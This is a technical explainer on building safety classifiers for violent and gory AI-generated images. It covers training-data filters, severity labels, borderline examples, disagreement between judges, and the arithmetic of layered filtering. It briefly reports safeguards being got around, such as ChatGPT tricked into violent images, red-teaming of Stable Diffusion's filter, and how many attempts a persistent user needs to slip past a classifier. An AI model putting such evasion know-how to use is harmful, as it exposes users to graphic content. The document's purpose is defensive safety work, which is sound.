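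A developer can test these settings before the main training run. OpenAI trained a pair of smaller models to see what the DALL·E 2 filter did, and the same approach could compare a narrow gore filter, the same filter with surgery and make-up removed, and a broad violence filter. People would need to review the results rather than rely on an automated judge. Without such a test, deleting too much is safer than deleting too little because, as OpenAI explained with DALL·E 2, it is easier to add pictures later than to make a model forget them.

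## How classifiers that check generated content should be designed

Developers should train output classifiers on severe violence as well as mild, even if they have deleted every gory picture they could find from the generator's training data. The generator may still produce gore. If it learned from gory images that the filter didn't catch, its gory pictures probably resemble ones that a classifier has already missed. If it combined permitted images, its output can be more violent than anything in the training data.

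Fine-tuning can also change what a filtered model produces. Friedrich and colleagues' filtered model produced flagged pictures more often after fine-tuning on harmless images. Many products also let users upload pictures for editing, and no training filter has checked those. An output classifier therefore has to cover everything the rules prohibit, just as it would if the training data were unfiltered.

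### Labels for content and severity

Many safety classifiers answer a yes-or-no question. ShieldGemma 2, a Google model for checking both photographs and generated images, receives a picture and a written rule, and predicts whether the picture breaks the rule. Google explains in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) how it turns the prediction into a score:

score = (e^(Y/T) + α) / (e^(Y/T) + e^(N/T) + 2α)

Here Y and N are the log-likelihoods that the model assigns to the answers "Yes" and "No", and T and α are settings that make the score less extreme. A developer can choose any threshold on this score. But the score measures confidence, not severity, so raising the threshold can let through depictions of severe injuries that the classifier is unsure about.

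Labels should therefore record what a picture shows and, separately, how severe it is. *UniSAFE* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that both interpret and generate images, separates non-graphic harm, such as an assault or a brandished weapon, from gore, such as open wounds, exposed organs and severed limbs. Its categories also allow for neutral medical and educational pictures. A developer could expand this distinction into perhaps five levels, from a fight without injuries to a dismembered body, and add another label for context, such as surgery.

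The levels have to continue past the training filter's cut-off. If the generator trained on nothing above 5 on a ten-point scale, the output classifier still needs examples from 6 to 10, because it may give a low score to a kind of injury it has never trained on. The developer can keep the images that the training filter removed, under restricted access, and use them as examples, except for child abuse images, where the law forbids this. Pictures from the filtered generator are a poor substitute because they show only the gore that it produces readily.

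Severity labels would also make it easier to change the rules. A developer could block from level 3 upwards in one product and from level 4 in another, without retraining the classifier. Some classifiers can be given a new policy in words, but this doesn't always change what the classifier flags very much. When Google tested LlavaGuard on violent pictures, *precision*, the share of flagged pictures that broke Google's rule, was 36.8% with LlavaGuard's own policy and 39.8% with Google's.

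People also disagree about where the line between safe and unsafe falls. In *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), three of the researchers labelled 12,932 pictures as safe, unsafe or unusable. Their agreement was 0.47, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who see a bloody nose slightly differently have to give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, but they can pick neighbouring levels on a graded scale. Graded labels should therefore give the classifier less contradictory training data, although none of these studies tested this.

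### Examples close to the line

A classifier learns little about the boundary between acceptable and harmful images from obvious examples of either. Google therefore collected borderline examples to train ShieldGemma 2. It generated image prompts that an earlier classifier wrongly labeled as harmful or harmless, treating the labels from a larger Gemini-based model as correct, and added images made from those prompts to the training data.

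Google then tested several classifiers on about 500 generated pictures, of which 32% broke its rule on violence and gore. The last column estimates the number of false alarms from the published percentages:

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | False alarms among about 340 permitted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 90.4% | 80.3% | 35 |
| ShieldGemma 2 without borderline examples | 89.6% | 76.1% | 45 |
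| Gemma 3, the model it is based on | 82.2% | 78.2% | 37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 40.2% | 238 |
| LlavaGuard, with Google's policy | 100% | 39.8% | 242 |

With the borderline examples, the classifier raised about ten fewer false alarms and caught roughly one more violent picture, which is a modest gain. LlavaGuard's perfect recall is less impressive because it flagged about 80% of all the pictures.

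The comparison favours ShieldGemma 2 because Google wrote the policy, generated the test pictures with its own process, and used the best threshold for its own model. Google also relabelled pictures from UnsafeBench. Among those without prohibited violence, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4.1% and LlavaGuard 59.9%. Google did not report recall for violent pictures because so few remained after the relabelling.

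Matched pairs are another source of hard examples. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) pairs harmless and harmful prompts that share a situation. In one pair, a police officer either helps a fallen person up or injures someone. In another, karate students either hit a punching bag or break an opponent's jaw. The researchers wrote the pairs for steering generators, but they would suit a classifier too, since it could not rely on the uniform or the karate hall to tell the prompts apart.

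For gore, the permitted and prohibited examples in each pair need to be more alike than that. The permitted half should include nosebleeds, surgery, stage make-up and spilled ketchup. The prohibited half should include gore that is easy to overlook, such as a severed hand in a dark corner or a wound in a watercolour style. A developer that also prohibits realistic make-up should label it as prohibited.

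### Four judges, one dataset

Friedrich and colleagues had four classifiers label the same training images, and the results differed by a factor of ten. The table also shows how often each one flagged pictures from the model whose training data LlavaGuard had filtered:

| Judge | Machine-generated training images flagged | Real photographs flagged | Filtered model's pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
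| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 0.94% | 16.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72% | 1.07% | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 2.43% | 1.18% | 9.2% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 12.76% | 3.38% | 9.2% |

LlamaGuard-3 flagged by far the most training images but tied for the fewest generated images, so it was not simply the strictest classifier. A developer who chose it to check outputs because it seemed strict on training data would have blocked about half as many images as with ShieldGemma 2. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the differences to the classifiers' policies, coverage and strictness.

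Rando, Paleka and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that Stable Diffusion's early open safety checker aimed to catch sexual content and ignored violence and gore. Because of this limited coverage, we can learn almost nothing from its 9.2% figure about how much violence the model produced.

The judges also disagreed about individual images. Among the 7.85 million training images that LlavaGuard passed, at least one other judge flagged 1.15 million, but in 93% of those cases only one did. Blocking whatever any judge flags would therefore be far stricter than requiring two to agree. Without human labels, the counts can't show which policy would be more accurate. All the judges' results show that filtering helps, but their estimates of the absolute rate of gore differ by a factor of two, and a developer needs that rate to know how much gore reaches users.

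### Photographs and generated images

Generated pictures can look unlike the photographs on which many classifiers trained. Qu and colleagues compared eight classifiers on real images from LAION-5B and on pictures from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number and is 1 for a perfect classifier. These are the results for violence:

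| Classifier | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| Q16 | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.606 | 0.629 |
| LLaVA | 0.413 | 0.632 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.247 | 0.533 |

Q16 was trained on real images and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images and did much better on them. The other three are general-purpose models, and some did better on generated images while others did worse, so training data can't explain all the differences. F1 also depends on how common violence is in each collection, so the two columns are hard to compare directly.

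Qu and colleagues ran a smaller test that avoids this problem. They took realistic unsafe images that the classifiers had recognised and made versions that looked increasingly like oil paintings or were cut into increasingly fine grids. After removing versions in which the content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The three classifiers, all trained on real images, generally recognised fewer variations as the style became stronger or the grid finer. The sample is small, but the content stayed the same, so the style and layout probably caused the decline.

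Those pictures came from the generators of 2024 and earlier, and current models produce fewer obvious oddities, but checkers still need to be tested on generated images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three checkers with human verdicts on 400 generated pictures. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with people on 59.0% of them, a classifier from the earlier study *Unsafe Diffusion* on 73.5%, and a moderation API on 89.2%. The researchers chose their checker based on this result, and a developer can run the same comparison with a few hundred pictures from its own generator.

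Training a classifier on generated images does not guarantee good results either. ShieldGemma 2 was trained on both real and generated images, but it rated as safe 55.5% of the generated images that people in the Global South considered harmful and submitted for *Going PLACES* (2026). Some of these images may have been harmful in ways that its three categories don't cover. It did best on violent or graphic images, which is mildly encouraging for detecting gore. However, *InGuard* (2026) advises testing gore coverage separately, because widely used detectors were built to find different things.

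The test set should also include badly drawn pictures, since Friedrich and colleagues' judge probably misclassified malformed bodies as naked or injured in images that a model generated early in its training. A classifier trained on photographs may have had no examples of malformations such as an arm with two elbows.

### Harm in the whole scene

To distinguish an image of a wound from a harmless image with the same parts, a classifier has to judge how the parts relate. A classifier that blocks any image containing flesh, red liquid and a living body would also block a picture of a person beside a butcher's counter. One that only searches for forbidden objects could miss the wound, since none of those parts is forbidden.

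Work on other kinds of harm suggests that many classifiers are poor at judging what a picture as a whole means. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, studied generated pictures that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as a diagram of a dangerous procedure or a forged record. They tested classifiers on 500 pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful:

| Classifier | Input | Harmful pictures caught |
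|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Picture | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Picture | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture and prompt | 43.0% |
| Shieldstral | Picture | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4, one overall verdict | Picture | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4, separate conditions | Picture | 90.8% |

Rules against nudity and gore don't cover forged records, which explains part of the failure. Still, LlavaGuard caught every violent picture in Google's test and almost nothing here, so a recall figure is useful only for the kind of content it was measured on.

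The two GPT-5.4 results show that performance depends on how the model is asked. For the first, the model gave a single verdict under a general policy. For the second, Zhu and colleagues defined three conditions for each of five harmful uses: the relevant content is present, the harm is substantial, and the picture helps cause it. The system checked these separately and called a picture unsafe if all three held for at least one use, unless the context made the picture harmless. This took an average of 1.57 model calls per picture instead of one. A much smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved by a similar amount, from 49.8% to 80.4%.

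Neither method flagged any of 200 harmless pictures of the same types, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. But Zhu and colleagues wrote the conditions for the same five uses they tested, so the method would probably do less well on harms they had not anticipated. For gore, a developer could ask in turn whether there is a body, whether it is injured, how severe the injury is, and whether the context is medical. The first question would rule out spilled paint, and the second would rule out the butcher's counter. The experiment didn't include this sequence of questions, so the developer would have to test it.

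A set of images can be harmful even when each image is harmless on its own, so a product that draws comic strips should check the finished page as well as each panel. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested moderation tools on sets of individually harmless images, joining each set into one image. OpenAI's moderation model caught 16.4% of the harmful sets, and Llama Guard 4 caught only 5.6%. Tencent's service caught 30.0%, but it also flagged 16.7% of the harmless sets. The researchers' own model did worse on gore and sexual content than on weapons and drugs, which they attribute to less clear boundaries in the first two categories.

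A picture and a text can combine in the same way. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a fire with a question about the warmest place to put one's hands. Two models that answer questions about images responded safely in only 26.3% and 13.2% of such cases. The researchers fine-tuned both models on 700 photographs, each with one harmless question and one that was dangerous only in combination with the picture. Safe answers rose to 69.5% and 73.7%, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.2% to between 6% and 7%. The experiment measured answers, not the classification of generated pictures, but it shows that a small set of well-matched pairs can teach a model to consider a picture and a text together.

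An output classifier should have access to the prompt, because Llama Guard 4's recall nearly tripled in Zhu and colleagues' test when it was given the prompt. But the classifier must not treat a picture as safer because its prompt was harmless. In June 2026, ChatGPT produced gruesome images without being asked for them, according to a BBC report summarised in Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026).

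That case does not show where ChatGPT's ability to draw gore came from. The researcher who found the problem wrote that the images reflect the model's training data, but he had not tested this, and outsiders can't inspect the data. The model may have learned from gore that a filter missed, from news or medical pictures that OpenAI kept on purpose, or from milder images that it combined. The output classifier has to block the picture in all three cases.

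### What gets past both layers

Suppose an output classifier misses 5% of unsafe pictures, whichever model made them. With unsafe prompts, Friedrich and colleagues' model produced unsafe pictures 22.8% of the time after training on unfiltered data and 18.3% after training on filtered data. The shares that would reach users are

22.8% × 0.05 ≈ 1.1%

18.3% × 0.05 ≈ 0.9%

The output classifier cuts the rate of unsafe pictures by a factor of 20, while the training filter cuts it by a fifth. The filter is still worth using because, over a million unsafe requests, it would keep about 2,250 more unsafe pictures from users.

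Persistent users would still get unsafe pictures past the classifier. If attempts are independent, a user would need 262 attempts with the unfiltered model, or 326 with the filtered one, for a 95% chance of getting at least one through. In both cases, the classifier would block about 57 pictures during those attempts, so a developer who reviews accounts with many blocked pictures would have plenty of warning.

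The assumed miss rate of 5% may be too low. ShieldGemma 2 missed 9.6% of the violent pictures in Google's own test, and at that rate the results would be 2.2% and 1.8%. The developer could lower the classifier's threshold to miss fewer violent pictures, but that would block more harmless ones, and most people ask for harmless pictures. If a service generates a million pictures, of which 1,000 are gory, a classifier that misses 5% of the gory ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 950 gory pictures and 9,990 harmless ones.

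With severity levels, the service could block the pictures that the classifier rates as severe and send the doubtful ones to a slower, more accurate model. Qu and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4V, their best classifier, took 50 minutes and cost about $20 per 1,000 images. A service could not check every image at that price, but it could check the roughly 1% that a cheaper classifier had flagged. Because the second model can only correct false alarms, the first one's threshold has to be low enough to flag nearly all the gore.

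### When both layers miss the same pictures

The calculation's assumption that the classifier misses 5% of the pictures from either model may be wrong if the developer uses the same classifier to filter the training data. Gore that the classifier misses stays in the data, the generator learns from it, and the classifier then misses similar gore in the generated pictures.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a tenth of the unfiltered model's unsafe pictures show an unusual kind of injury. The classifier misses 41% of these and 1% of the others, which averages 5%. Filtering the training data with the same classifier lowers the unsafe rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, but the whole reduction comes from the ordinary kind:

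| | Ordinary kind | Unusual kind | Share that reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 20.5% | 2.3% | 1.14% |
| Filtered model | 16.0% | 2.3% | 1.10% |

The training filter still removes a fifth of the unsafe pictures, but the output classifier would have blocked almost all of those anyway, so the share that reaches users hardly changes. If the two layers failed independently, that share would have fallen to 0.92%.

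In Friedrich and colleagues' main experiment, LlavaGuard both filtered the training images and judged the results, so this problem could have distorted their measurements. LlavaGuard flagged 19% fewer pictures from the filtered model than from the unfiltered one. Of the other three judges, LlamaGuard-3 and ShieldGemma 2 each flagged 16% fewer, and the Stable Diffusion checker flagged 23% fewer. The benefit of filtering was therefore not just an effect of using LlavaGuard twice. But this comparison can't reveal an injury that all four judges miss.

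Two classifiers can share a weakness if they learned from labels from the same source. Gemini labelled ShieldGemma 2's training data, so another classifier trained on Gemini's labels could repeat the same mistakes. Google also selected the real images for ShieldGemma 2 by their captions, keeping those with captions that another classifier rated at least slightly likely to break a rule. Violent images with innocent captions would therefore rarely have entered the training set. A developer should use different classifiers for the two layers, and train them on images from different sources with labels from different people or models.

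Two different classifiers may still do badly on the same pictures. A filtered generator may produce more borderline pictures, which are harder for any classifier, and a miss rate measured on blatant gore would then be too low. The developer should measure the miss rate on pictures from the filtered generator itself, with people as the judges. The output classifier can't also be the judge, because it would count every picture it let through as safe.

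The reviewers should look at pictures that were generated from unsafe prompts and passed by the classifier. In the example with a 5% miss rate and independent layers, about 11 of every 1,000 such pictures from the filtered model would be unsafe, so a few days of work would reveal the problem. In the service that made a million pictures, only about one in 20,000 of those that passed would be gory, so reviewers who sampled ordinary traffic might find none.
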